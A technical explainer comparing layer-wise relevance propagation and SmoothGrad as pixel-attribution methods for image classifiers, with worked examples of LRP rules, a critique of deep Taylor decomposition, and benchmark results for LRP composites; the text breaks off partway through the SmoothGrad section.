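# Layer-wise relevance propagation and SmoothGrad: two ways to explain an image classifier's decisions

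## What a pixel attribution map is meant to show

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and SmoothGrad are two methods for explaining why a neural network gave an image a particular label. Both take a trained network, an image and a class, and return an attribution map, a heatmap that scores each pixel for its part in the network's output for that class. LRP divides the output among the pixels by working backward through the network. SmoothGrad measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, and averages that measurement over many noisy copies of the image. People use these maps to check whether a classifier relies on sensible evidence. Samek, Montavon and colleagues warn in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) that a model used in medical diagnosis may exploit image artefacts unrelated to the disease. Researchers disagree about whether either method's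 maps are good enough for this check.

### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and computes a score (or logit) for each class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Attribution methods usually work on the score rather than the probability. The probability of "dog" can rise just because the score for "cat" has fallen, so Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used the score when they generated images typical of a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013).

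Layers of neurons connect the image to the class scores. Each neuron multiplies the values xᵢ from the layer below by weights wᵢ, sums the results, and adds a bias b, which gives z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. It then applies a nonlinear function to z. In image networks this is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Training sets the weights and biases. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), the early layers slide small filters across the image, using the same weights at every position. Simonyan and colleagues trained their CNN on 1.2 million labelled images. It had five convolutional layers, followed by fully connected layers that ended in 1,000 class scores.

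The forward pass computes the class scores from the image. The backward pass goes from one class score back to the pixels and computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the class score changes when each pixel value changes a little. It starts with the number 1 at the class score. Each neuron then adds up the signals from all the neurons it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. A ReLU passes the signal through unchanged if its input was positive in the forward pass, and otherwise sets it to zero. A single backward pass computes the gradient for every pixel.

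A heatmap of these derivatives is a gradient map, also often called a saliency map or sensitivity map. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative and, at each pixel, kept the largest of the three values for the colour channels.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Suppose a classifier with no ReLU takes an image of only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and computes the class score S = 3x₁ + x₂ + 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the image has x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.8, S is 1.6.

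The weights, 3 and 1, measure sensitivity, which is how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Multiplying each weight by its pixel's value gives 0.3 and 0.8, which measure contribution, or how much of the 1.6 each pixel supplied. The remaining 0.5 comes from the bias. The first pixel ranks higher on sensitivity and the second on contribution, and both rankings are correct. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) makes the same distinction, calling sensitivity "local" attribution and contribution "global" attribution.

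Measuring a pixel's contribution, unlike measuring sensitivity, requires a baseline, which is a reference image that represents absent information. Multiplying a weight by the pixel's value implicitly uses black (zero) as the baseline. Mid-grey (0.5) would be equally legitimate but would give a different result.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the image | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Sensitivity (weight) | 3 | 1 |
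| Contribution against a black baseline | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Contribution against a mid-grey baseline | −1.2 | 0.3 |

Changing the baseline can make a pixel count against the class even though the classifier has not changed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) justifies using a baseline by analogy with how people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For object recognition, it suggests a black image, on which the network's output is close to zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) illustrates a drawback of this choice with a black ball on a white background. If black is 0, every pixel of the ball has a contribution of zero, even if the classifier used the ball to recognise the image.

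In a linear classifier, a pixel's contribution is the classifier's sensitivity to that pixel times the pixel's distance from its baseline value. This relation breaks down in a real network. Near any one image, a ReLU network behaves like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradient, because a small enough change leaves the same ReLUs switched on. But the weights and bias of this local classifier differ from image to image, and they may change even a short distance away.

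Gradient times input, the obvious measure of a pixel's contribution, multiplies the gradient map by the image pixel by pixel, but it can mislead. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, show this using a single ReLU neuron with a weight of 1 and a bias of −10. At an input of 9.9, the neuron outputs 0 and the method assigns the input a contribution of 0. At 10.1, the neuron outputs 0.1, and the method assigns 10.1 to the input and −10 to the bias. The input's contribution therefore rises by 10.1 when the output rises by only 0.1.

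Gradient times input adds up to the class score in a ReLU network without biases, because the local bias is always zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, therefore slightly overstates the case in saying that it adds up to the full output only when the function is linear. Image classifiers ordinarily have biases, though, and even a correct total would not show whether each pixel got the right share.

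### Saturation and shattered gradients

A pixel can matter a great deal to the class score even when the gradient at that pixel is close to zero, an effect called saturation. For example, a dog detector might respond to ears, with one ear enough to push its output to the maximum of 1. If a photograph shows two ears, making either one slightly clearer or fainter doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero at both, and so is gradient times input. A gradient map therefore leaves both ears blank, even though the output would be 0 without them. Shrikumar and colleagues use a two-input network of this form and point out that hiding one input at a time also fails, because the other input keeps the output the same.

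Sundararajan and colleagues turned this point into a formal requirement, which plain gradients fail to meet. If an image and its baseline differ in only one feature and the network's outputs for them differ, that feature must receive a non-zero score.

Shattered gradients are a different problem, in which the gradient may be large but changes sharply between nearly identical images. Samek and colleagues illustrated this by feeding VGG-16, a widely used CNN, consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster from frame to frame than the score itself. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the gradient at a single pixel as they moved in tiny steps from one image to a copy with too little added noise for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for the pixel's red, green and blue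 values fluctuated strongly.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) introduced the term "shattered gradients" in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. They plotted the gradients of ReLU networks with one input and one output at 256 evenly spaced input values. Neighbouring inputs had related gradients when the network had a single hidden layer, but with 24 layers the plot looked like white noise. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer, which leaves about a thousandth after ten layers.

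However, their analysis covers untrained networks, and they expected shattering to lessen during training. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer, also slow the decay considerably. So we cannot use the theorem to determine how severe shattering is in a particular trained classifier. The barbell video and the single-pixel plot are better evidence on that, but they are illustrations from a handful of images.

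Smilkov and colleagues concede that the speckle in a gradient map might accurately describe the network, since pixels scattered across the image may really be central to its decision. But they conjecture that the speckle mostly comes from meaningless local variation. To settle the matter, one would have to know what the network actually used.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

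An attribution map is faithful to the extent that it matches what the classifier uses, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. This distinction is standard in work on language systems, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on it in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*.

Suppose a classifier has learned to label photographs "dog" when they show grass, because most dogs in its training set stood on a lawn. One map outlines the dog and another highlights the grass. The grass map is the faithful one, and only from it could people tell that the classifier may fail on a dog indoors. Most people would still prefer the outline. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it.

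These two standards are easy to confuse. Simonyan and colleagues used gradient maps to locate objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest and got 46.4% of the test images wrong, against 29.9% for the winner, even though their network was trained without object outlines. This result is good evidence that gradient maps carry information about where objects are, but much weaker evidence about what the classifier relied on. Smilkov and colleagues judged maps partly by whether the highlights stayed on the object and off the background. In the lawn example, that criterion would count against the faithful map.

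Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a real image of this kind, a cabbage butterfly on a leaf. Their method highlighted pixels on the leaf as well as on the butterfly. They argue that context may well help the classifier here, so a high share of attribution inside a box around the object doesn't prove that the map is good. But they couldn't show that the network used the leaf.

An attribution map can't be checked against a known right answer. Anyone with access to the network can read its weights, but the weights don't include a list of reasons for its decisions. A human-drawn outline of a dog shows where the dog is in the photograph, not which pixels the network relied on. Another possible check is to delete pixels and measure the change in the score, but the score may fall only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training set. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of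 an empirical test that separated errors caused by the altered images from those caused by a misbehaving network or a misbehaving attribution method.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two attribution methods is correct is usually ill-posed, a deeper difficulty that would remain even with perfect access. Their example is the function f = x₁x₂ at the point where both inputs equal 1, so the output is 1. They apply Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the input minus the baseline. Two baselines give different attributions, each correct for its baseline. From (0, 0), each input receives ½, and from (1, 0), the first input receives 0 and the second receives 1.

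A map that gives credit to a pixel the function ignores is still wrong under either baseline, and researchers can sometimes build artificial images in which they know where the evidence is. For ordinary photographs and networks, they have to rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advises researchers not to claim faithfulness until someone solves this problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis about language models, still treats it as open.

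Some of the disagreement between LRP and SmoothGrad may arise only because LRP measures contribution and SmoothGrad measures sensitivity. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) trained a ReLU network on data simulated from a formula in which three of the four features each added their own value to the outcome. For those three, SmoothGrad returned roughly 1 whatever the feature's value. Gradient times input, which in that network coincides with the simplest form of LRP, returned scores that followed each feature's actual effect. Koenen and Wright argue that attribution methods disagree mainly because they measure effects in different ways, and less because some explain better than others. Their data were tables with four columns, so the result may not carry over in full to images with tens of thousands of pixels. A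 doctor who looks at a heatmap usually wants to know what the classifier relied on, whichever quantity the colours represent.

Researchers have responded to these difficulties in three ways. The developers of LRP measure each pixel's contribution by passing the class score backward layer by layer and dividing it among the neurons under rules meant to preserve the total. Smilkov and colleagues still measure sensitivity, but try to reduce the gradient's instability by averaging it over noisy copies of the image. Sceptics would not rely on either map as evidence of what a classifier used, since a heatmap can look convincing for reasons that have little to do with the network.

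## The case for layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to divide a classifier's output score among the input pixels. If a network gives "dog" a score of 5, the pixel scores should add up to 5, and each should be the part of the 5 that came from that pixel. A linear classifier needs no special method for this, because each weight times its pixel value is already that pixel's share of the output. Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues, who applied LRP to the way people walk in *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, describe it as extending this decomposition to deep networks.

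### Dividing up a score

Bach and colleagues considered using the gradient as an explanation but rejected it. In their setting, the score is positive if the classifier has found the object and negative if it hasn't. Zero is the point of greatest uncertainty, so an explanation should identify what raised the image's score above zero. The gradient at the image isn't directly related to how high the score is, and it may point toward a nearby peak in the score rather than toward the closest image with a score of zero.

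Pixel scores can be positive or negative, so a map can show evidence for or against a class. In Bach and colleagues' example photographs from PASCAL VOC 2009, the tails of aeroplanes consistently received negative scores for "aeroplane", while blue sky seemed to add to the score. Someone checking the classifier would want to know about the sky. These classifiers were an older type that counts local image features, so the example illustrates the principle but doesn't test it on a neural network.

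The idea that zero marks indecision fits a classifier with one yes-or-no output better than a network with 1,000 class scores. Adding the same number to all 1,000 scores would leave every probability unchanged but would change the total that LRP divides. Samek and colleagues show how the choice of total affects the explanation of a photograph of a car and a locomotive. Both vehicles received positive relevance when they divided the score for "passenger car", but the locomotive's relevance turned negative when they divided the logarithm of that class's odds instead, because evidence for a locomotive lowers the probability of a car.

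LRP reaches the pixels in steps. It starts with the class score S at the output and hands it down one layer at a time, and the amount that a neuron or pixel receives is its relevance, R. Conservation requires the total relevance to stay the same at every layer:

S = Σ R (last hidden layer) = … = Σ R (first hidden layer) = Σ R (pixels)

Layer-wise relevance propagation is designed so that each neuron passes back as much relevance as it receives. Samek and colleagues compare this to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, under which the current into a junction equals the current out of it. Because the relevance scores add up, people can sum them over part of an image or over many images, for example to estimate how much of a class score comes from the background across a whole dataset.

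Conservation alone doesn't produce a good explanation, as Bach and colleagues point out. Suppose two pixels contribute 3 and −1 to a linear classifier's score of 2. Dividing the 2 in proportion to the contributions' absolute values would give the pixels 1.5 and 0.5. The total is right, but the map doesn't show that the second pixel counted against the class. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that many procedures can satisfy, so the explanation depends on the rule for dividing relevance at each neuron.

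### The basic rule

Every LRP rule discussed here has the form

Rᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼRⱼ

where Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, and qᵢⱼ is the fraction of it that goes to neuron or pixel i in the layer below. If the fractions leaving each neuron add up to 1, the rule conserves relevance. The rules differ only in how they compute the fractions.

The simplest rule, LRP-0, divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their signed contributions. In the forward pass, input i has a value aᵢ and contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j, where wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. The neuron's total input zⱼ is the sum of these contributions plus the bias. LRP-0 sets qᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ / zⱼ, so an input that supplied 40% of the neuron's total input gets 40% of the neuron's relevance.

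A network small enough to work by hand shows what this does. It has two pixels, two hidden neurons and no biases:

- x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2
- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3
- h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) = 1
- S = 2h₁ − h₂ = 5

The first hidden neuron, h₁, contributes 6 to the score and the second, h₂, contributes −1, so those are their relevances. The pixels contribute 1 and 2 to h₁, so they receive one third and two thirds of its relevance, or 2 and 4. They contribute 3 and −2 to h₂, whose total input is 1, so they receive 3 times and −2 times its relevance, or −3 and 2.

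| | From h₁ | From h₂ | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| x₂ | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | −1 | 5 |

The second pixel receives positive relevance through h₂ because it reduces the activation of a neuron that lowers the class score. The first pixel has negative relevance because it raises the class score through h₁ but lowers it more through h₂.

### The link to gradient times input

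Gradient times input gives the same two numbers. Near this image both ReLUs are on, so the score is S = 2(x₁ + x₂) − (3x₁ − x₂) = −x₁ + 3x₂. The gradient is (−1, 3), and multiplying it by the image (1, 2) gives (−1, 6).

This equality holds for every image in a ReLU network. To see why, write each neuron's relevance as its output times some factor c, so that Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ. If the neuron is on, its output aⱼ equals its total input zⱼ, and LRP-0 becomes

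Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) zⱼcⱼ = aᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ

The total input cancels and leaves cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ, where the sum runs over the neurons that are on. Neurons that are off output zero, so they have no relevance to pass down. The backward pass computes the gradient in exactly this way, and both computations start with c = 1 at the class score. At the pixels, c is therefore the gradient, and R is the gradient times the pixel value. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) credit Shrikumar and colleagues with first noting this equality in 2016. Ancona and colleagues were among those who noted it again later.

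The equality weakens the original argument against gradients. Bach and colleagues had rejected the gradient at the image as a basis for dividing the score, but their simplest rule multiplies that gradient by the image. LRP-0 still measures contribution rather than sensitivity, but it shares the gradient's instability. In the worked network, h₂ switches off when x₂ reaches 3. As x₂ moves from 2.99 to 3.01, the score hardly changes (7.97 to 8.02), but the LRP-0 relevance of x₁ jumps from −1 to 2. A deep network has many such switching points.

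Biases leave the equality intact but break conservation. Bach and colleagues show that the inputs of neuron j receive a total of Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ), and the rest goes to the bias bⱼ. If h₁ had a bias of 1, its output would be 4 and the score would be 7. The pixels would still receive −1 and 6, and the other 2 would go to the bias.

A negative bias can add relevance. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a single neuron with a bias of −10 and an output of 0.1. The formula multiplies this output by 101, so the input receives a relevance of 10.1. Bach and colleagues suggest that the leftover amount could go to the neuron's inputs. This restores the total relevance, but the pixels then carry some relevance that did not come from any pixel.

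### Rules that tame the basic rule

LRP-0 has a further problem when a neuron's contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron receives 100 and −99.9, its total input is 0.1, and the rule multiplies its relevance by 1,000 for one input and by −999 for the other. The epsilon rule moves the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε:

qᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))

With ε = 1, the two factors in this example shrink to about 91 and −91. The rule reduces the relevance passing through every neuron, most strongly where the total input is small, and the lost relevance is not passed to other neurons. In the worked network, an ε of 1 (large for numbers of this size) gives pixel scores of 0 and 3.33, so a third of the class score is lost. A very large ε removes nearly all the relevance, but a small one changes little. For example, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice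 in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, left the epsilon rule out of their results table because its figures were identical to those of LRP-0.

The gamma rule increases the positive weights before dividing:

qᵢⱼ = aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺)

Here w⁺ equals w if the weight is positive and 0 otherwise, so γ = 1 doubles every positive weight and leaves the negative ones unchanged. In the worked network, the score of 5 now gives h₁ a relevance of 5.45 and h₂ only −0.45. The pixels receive 1.14 and 3.86.

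The gamma rule is meant to smooth the map. Under LRP-0, a neuron influences the map at full strength as soon as it switches on. Under the gamma rule, a neuron whose positive and negative inputs almost cancel has little influence, which grows gradually as the positive inputs come to dominate. When x₂ crosses 3 in the worked network, the relevance of x₁ no longer jumps and only goes from 1.99 to 2.00. Samek and colleagues compare this to SmoothGrad, but note that LRP smooths inside the network and needs only one backward pass. They recommend the rule for the convolutional layers near the image. However, the rule makes the map understate evidence against the class, and does so more as γ grows.

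The alpha-beta rule divides the positive and the negative contributions separately:

qᵢⱼ = α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻, with α − β = 1

(Bach and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign and require α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign.) Positive and negative contributions can no longer cancel in the denominator, so the rule doesn't need a stabiliser that absorbs relevance. The user also decides how much weight negative evidence gets. But the fractions add up to 1 only if a neuron receives both positive and negative contributions. In the worked network, h₁ receives only positive ones, so with α = 2 and β = 1 the formula would pass down twice its relevance unless the software treats such neurons as a special case.

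Setting α = 1 and β = 0 avoids this and gives the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions. In the worked network, h₂ then receives no relevance, and the pixels receive 1.67 and 3.33. In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) note that the gamma rule approaches z-plus as γ increases, and prove that under z-plus each pixel's share of the total lies between 0 and 1, however large the network's weights are.

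Z-plus maps are stable and visually pleasing, but they can't show evidence against a class that has a positive score. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that every sign in the map can flip if the class score is negative. In deep networks, positive-only rules can also produce maps that barely change with the chosen class or the weights of the upper layers.

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Total | Main purpose | Side effect |
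|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | −1 | 6 | 5 | Follow each signed contribution | As unstable as the gradient |
| LRP-epsilon, ε = 1 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | Avoid dividing by almost zero | Loses relevance |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | 1.14 | 3.86 | 5 | Smooth the map | Understates negative evidence |
| Z-plus | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 | Keep the values bounded | Removes negative evidence |

### The pixel layer

Pixels need their own rule because their values differ from the outputs of hidden ReLU neurons, which are never negative and are zero when the neuron is off. A pixel value of zero is just a colour, and many networks first rescale the image so that some values are negative.

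The usual choice is the box rule, or zB rule, which Bermúdez Schettino (2022), in *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, lists among the standard rules. It uses the lowest and highest possible pixel values, l and h, and replaces the contribution xᵢwᵢⱼ by

xᵢwᵢⱼ − lwᵢⱼ⁺ − hwᵢⱼ⁻

where w⁻ is the weight if it is negative and 0 otherwise. For a positive weight this equals (xᵢ − l)wᵢⱼ, so the rule compares the pixel with the darkest possible value. For a negative weight it equals (xᵢ − h)wᵢⱼ, which compares the pixel with the brightest. Neither can be negative.

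With the box rule, the pixels of the black ball on a white background no longer have to score zero. If black is 0 and white is 1, a black pixel with a weight of −1 contributes (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1, so a neuron that responds to darkness can pass relevance to the ball. In Bermúdez Schettino's example, a photograph of a castle, using LRP-0 throughout the network gave the same noisy map as gradient times input. Switching only the pixel layer to the box rule made the map much less noisy.

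Another option is the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs, regardless of their values. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show that users can control the coarseness of a map by applying this rule to more or fewer layers near the image. For the class "tiger cat", the same network and image produce a map that highlights the pattern of the fur when few layers use the rule, and the general area of the cat when many do.

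### What a change of sign means

All four maps of the worked network give x₂ more relevance than x₁, but whether x₁ counts for or against the class depends on the rule. Its score is −1, 0, 1.14 or 1.67. Three of the four maps conserve the total exactly, so conservation isn't enough to determine which score is right.

In a network this small, we can test what x₁ does by changing it. Raising it slightly lowers the score, which agrees with the −1 from LRP-0. Removing it, by setting it to 0 while x₂ stays at 2, also lowers the score, from 5 to 4, which suggests that x₁ was raising the score. As x₁ decreases to 0, the score first rises to 5.33, where h₂ switches off, and then falls. If x₂ is absent, adding x₁ lowers the score from 0 to −1, so whether x₁ raises or lowers the score depends on whether x₂ is present.

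Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, would average these two effects and give x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ all 5. Samek and colleagues note that this is the only division that meets a certain list of fairness conditions. None of the three conserving LRP maps gives these scores.

A supporter of LRP can reasonably reply that x₁ has no true sign, because its effect depends on x₂, and that each rule is a convention for dividing their joint effect. But this weakens the claim that LRP shows how much each pixel contributed, since the claim makes sense only if the rule is specified. A doctor who sees a region marked as evidence against a disease will take that as a fact about the classifier, even though a different rule might have marked the same region as evidence for the disease. There has to be some reason for choosing one rule over another, and supporters have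 offered a mathematical derivation and tests on real images.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues provided the derivation in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015). It uses the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function f at the point x using its value and gradient at another point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ gᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

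Here gᵢ is the gradient at x̃. If f(x̃) is zero, the baseline x̃ is called a root point, and the terms of the sum divide all of f(x) among the inputs. Ideally, the root point is the same photograph with the object removed and the trees and sky unchanged.

Finding such an image for a whole network is hard. The nearest root point often looks identical to the original photograph, because tiny changes spread over thousands of pixels can reduce a class score to zero. The difference between the two images is then useless to a person as an explanation. Montavon and colleagues avoid this by expanding one neuron at a time, since a single neuron is a simple function whose root points are easy to find.

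In the worked network, h₂ equals 3x₁ − x₂ = 1 at the image (1, 2). It is zero everywhere on the line 3x₁ = x₂, and each point on that line gives a different division of the 1 between x₁ and x₂.

| Rule | Root point | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 3 × 1 = 3 | −1 × 2 = −2 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | (0.5, 1.5) | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Z-plus | (0.67, 2) | 3 × 0.33 = 1 | −1 × 0 = 0 |

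These shares are the fractions that the three rules use. LRP-0 compares the image with one in which everything is absent. Z-plus compares it with one in which only the inputs that excite the neuron are weaker, by just enough to silence it. The derivation makes the rules less arbitrary because it ties each one to a comparison with a specific alternative. It also offers some guidance on choosing between them. A root point should be a possible input to the layer, so for layers that receive ReLU outputs it shouldn't contain negative values. Montavon and colleagues originally proposed z-plus for every layer except the first.

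In a deep network, a hidden neuron's relevance depends on its output and on everything above it, so it isn't a simple function of the layer below. The derivation therefore expresses the relevance as aⱼcⱼ, the neuron's output times a factor, and treats the factor as constant.

Sixt and Landgraf criticize this construction's choice of root points. A first-order expansion is reliable only if the root point lies in the region around the image where the network's gradient stays the same. They prove that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge this region. The root point at each layer must still lie where the rest of the network, up to the class score, has the same gradient as it does for the image. The rules don't ensure this, and even the origin can fail to meet this condition. For example, a neuron with a bias of −1 outputs zero and has zero gradient when all its inputs are zero, so the origin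 isn't in the same region as an image that switches the neuron on.

They then show that the theory has problems even when the root points are valid. If the root points stay fixed while the input moves a little, the whole procedure reduces to the gradient times the difference between the image and its root point. This product is as unstable as the gradient that the procedure was supposed to improve on. If the root points move with the input, their movement adds a term to the formula. The theory places no limit on this term, so someone could choose root points that justify any map.

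Sixt and Landgraf also tested whether the rules yield valid root points. They built a network with three layers of ten neurons and random weights, fed it 1,000 random inputs, and compared the gradient at each input with the gradient at its root points. The gradients would always match if the root points were valid, but each of the four rules they tried, including LRP-0, gamma and z-plus, produced some mismatches. At some root points, the network's output was the same as for the original input, so comparing the two points could not explain that output. We can't infer from one small untrained network how often this happens in a real classifier, though Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse because their linear regions are smaller.

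The objection seems to me to refute the claim that the theory guarantees trustworthy maps. Sixt and Landgraf quote researchers who had called LRP trustworthy because of its theoretical underpinning, and that argument no longer works. The maps could still be good. Supporters have always presented the layer-by-layer model as an approximation, and a rule can work well without a proof, but the evidence that it does has to come from experiments.

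The choice of rule also remains open. In a 2019 overview that Sixt and Landgraf quote, Montavon and colleagues advise users to inspect the network's layers and "to ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". This is sensible advice for making a map readable, but when rules disagree about signs, it favors the rule whose map seems most plausible to a person, whether or not that map is faithful to the network.

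### Composites

Most recent work with LRP uses a composite, which assigns different rules to different layers to limit the effect of each rule's weaknesses. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe the usual pattern. The fully connected layers near the output get LRP-0 or the epsilon rule, which keep the negative evidence that separates one class from another. The convolutional layers get the alpha-beta rule, usually with α set to 1 or 2, because it resists shattered gradients. The pixels get the flat rule or the box rule.

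In the worked example, a composite with LRP-0 at the top and z-plus below gives h₁ a relevance of 6 and h₂ a relevance of −1. It passes all of the −1 to x₁, the only pixel that excites h₂, and the pixels receive 1 and 4 in total. The map reflects the negative evidence from h₂, which z-plus alone would drop.

In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues applied a composite of this kind to microscope images of tissue. They used the epsilon rule (ε = 1) in the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. Other composites are more elaborate. One listed by Bermúdez Schettino uses the box rule at the pixels, the gamma rule with γ = 0.25 in layers 1 to 16, the epsilon rule with ε = 0.25 in layers 17 to 30, and LRP-0 above that. Another lowers γ in stages from 0.5 near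 the image to 0 near the output. Someone has to choose each of these numbers, and the choice can change the map.

According to Kohlbrenner and colleagues, researchers had adopted composites because the maps looked better, but nobody had measured the improvement. Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured it on two collections of photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. They took about 10,000 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, many showing several kinds of object, and explained the scores of CaffeNet, a fairly shallow CNN. They also took 50,000 images from ImageNet, each with one labelled class, and explained the scores of the deeper VGG-16. They always explained the score for a correct label, whatever the network had predicted.

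Their main measure was the share of a map's positive relevance that fell inside the object's box. A large box contains a large share even by chance, so they also computed a weighted version, multiplying the share by the ratio of the image's area to the box's area. A map that spreads relevance evenly over the image scores 1 on the weighted version.

| | VOC, weighted | VOC, share in box | ImageNet, weighted | ImageNet, share in box |
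|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at the pixels | 2.72 | 53.2% | 1.90 | 71.4% |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.66 | 53.9% | 1.70 | 69.0% |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 2.13 | 48.0% | 1.35 | 63.2% |
| Z-plus in every layer | 1.49 | 40.3% | 1.61 | 69.9% |
| Even map | 1.00 | 32.2% | 1.00 | 54.7% |

Of the two single rules, LRP-0 does better on VOC but worse on ImageNet than z-plus. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute LRP-0's poor result on ImageNet to the greater depth of VGG-16, which makes shattered gradients worse. They suggest that z-plus does poorly on VOC because it tends to highlight every object in the picture, whichever class it is supposed to explain. The composites combine the strengths of both rules and score higher than either one on the weighted measure in both collections.

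The advantage is clear on VOC but much smaller on ImageNet. There, the composite with α = 1 put slightly less of its relevance inside the box than z-plus alone did (69.0% against 69.9%), and scored higher only on the weighted measure, which emphasises small objects. Kohlbrenner and colleagues therefore overstate the result a little when they say that composites consistently outperform the other methods.

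The measure also assumes that the networks rely on the object and not on its surroundings. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by painting over either the object or the surroundings with the average colour of the dataset. The score for the correct class fell more when they hid the object than when they hid the surroundings, especially if the object was small. This makes it likely that both networks rely mainly on the objects on average, but it can't show that they do so in any particular photograph. The measure also counts only positive relevance, so it can't show whether the negative scores are right, although keeping negative evidence is one of the main reasons for using a composite.

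Sixt and Landgraf add that composites work partly because distant parts of the image mix very little in a CNN's convolutional layers. The rules for the top layers can therefore brighten or dim whole regions of the map, while z-plus fills in the detail in the lower layers. The result would then carry over less well to networks that mix distant regions early.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues mainly compared versions of LRP with one another. The composites outperformed LRP-0, and therefore also gradient times input, which gives the same result as LRP-0 in these networks. But the experiment didn't include a gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image.

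## The case for averaging gradients over noisy copies

SmoothGrad uses the network's ordinary gradient, whereas LRP replaces the derivative rules with rules that someone has to choose layer by layer. Smilkov and colleagues changed only the images at which they computed the gradient. Because the gradient can fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images, they expected its average over nearby images to be more meaningful than its value at any one image.

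### The algorithm

To compute a SmoothGrad map for an image x and a class:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score for this noisy copy with an ordinary backward pass.
3. Repeat this n times with fresh noise, and average the n gradient maps pixel by pixel.

If S is the class score, ∇S its gradient and εₖ the noise in copy k, the map is

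SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇S(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

SmoothGrad averages each pixel's gradient across noisy copies of the image, whereas blurring a finished map averages neighbouring pixels. Blurring takes much less computation because it needs only one map. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compared the two on maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, using grids made of several pictures. Blurring usually concentrated the map better on the right picture.

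The user has to choose σ and n. Smilkov and colleagues tried several noise levels on five photographs of gazelles and found that a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked best. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, that is about 26 to 51, which produces clearly visible grain. Less noise left the speckle in place, and more noise erased the structure of the map. The maps became smoother as n increased, but there was little visible change above 50 copies.

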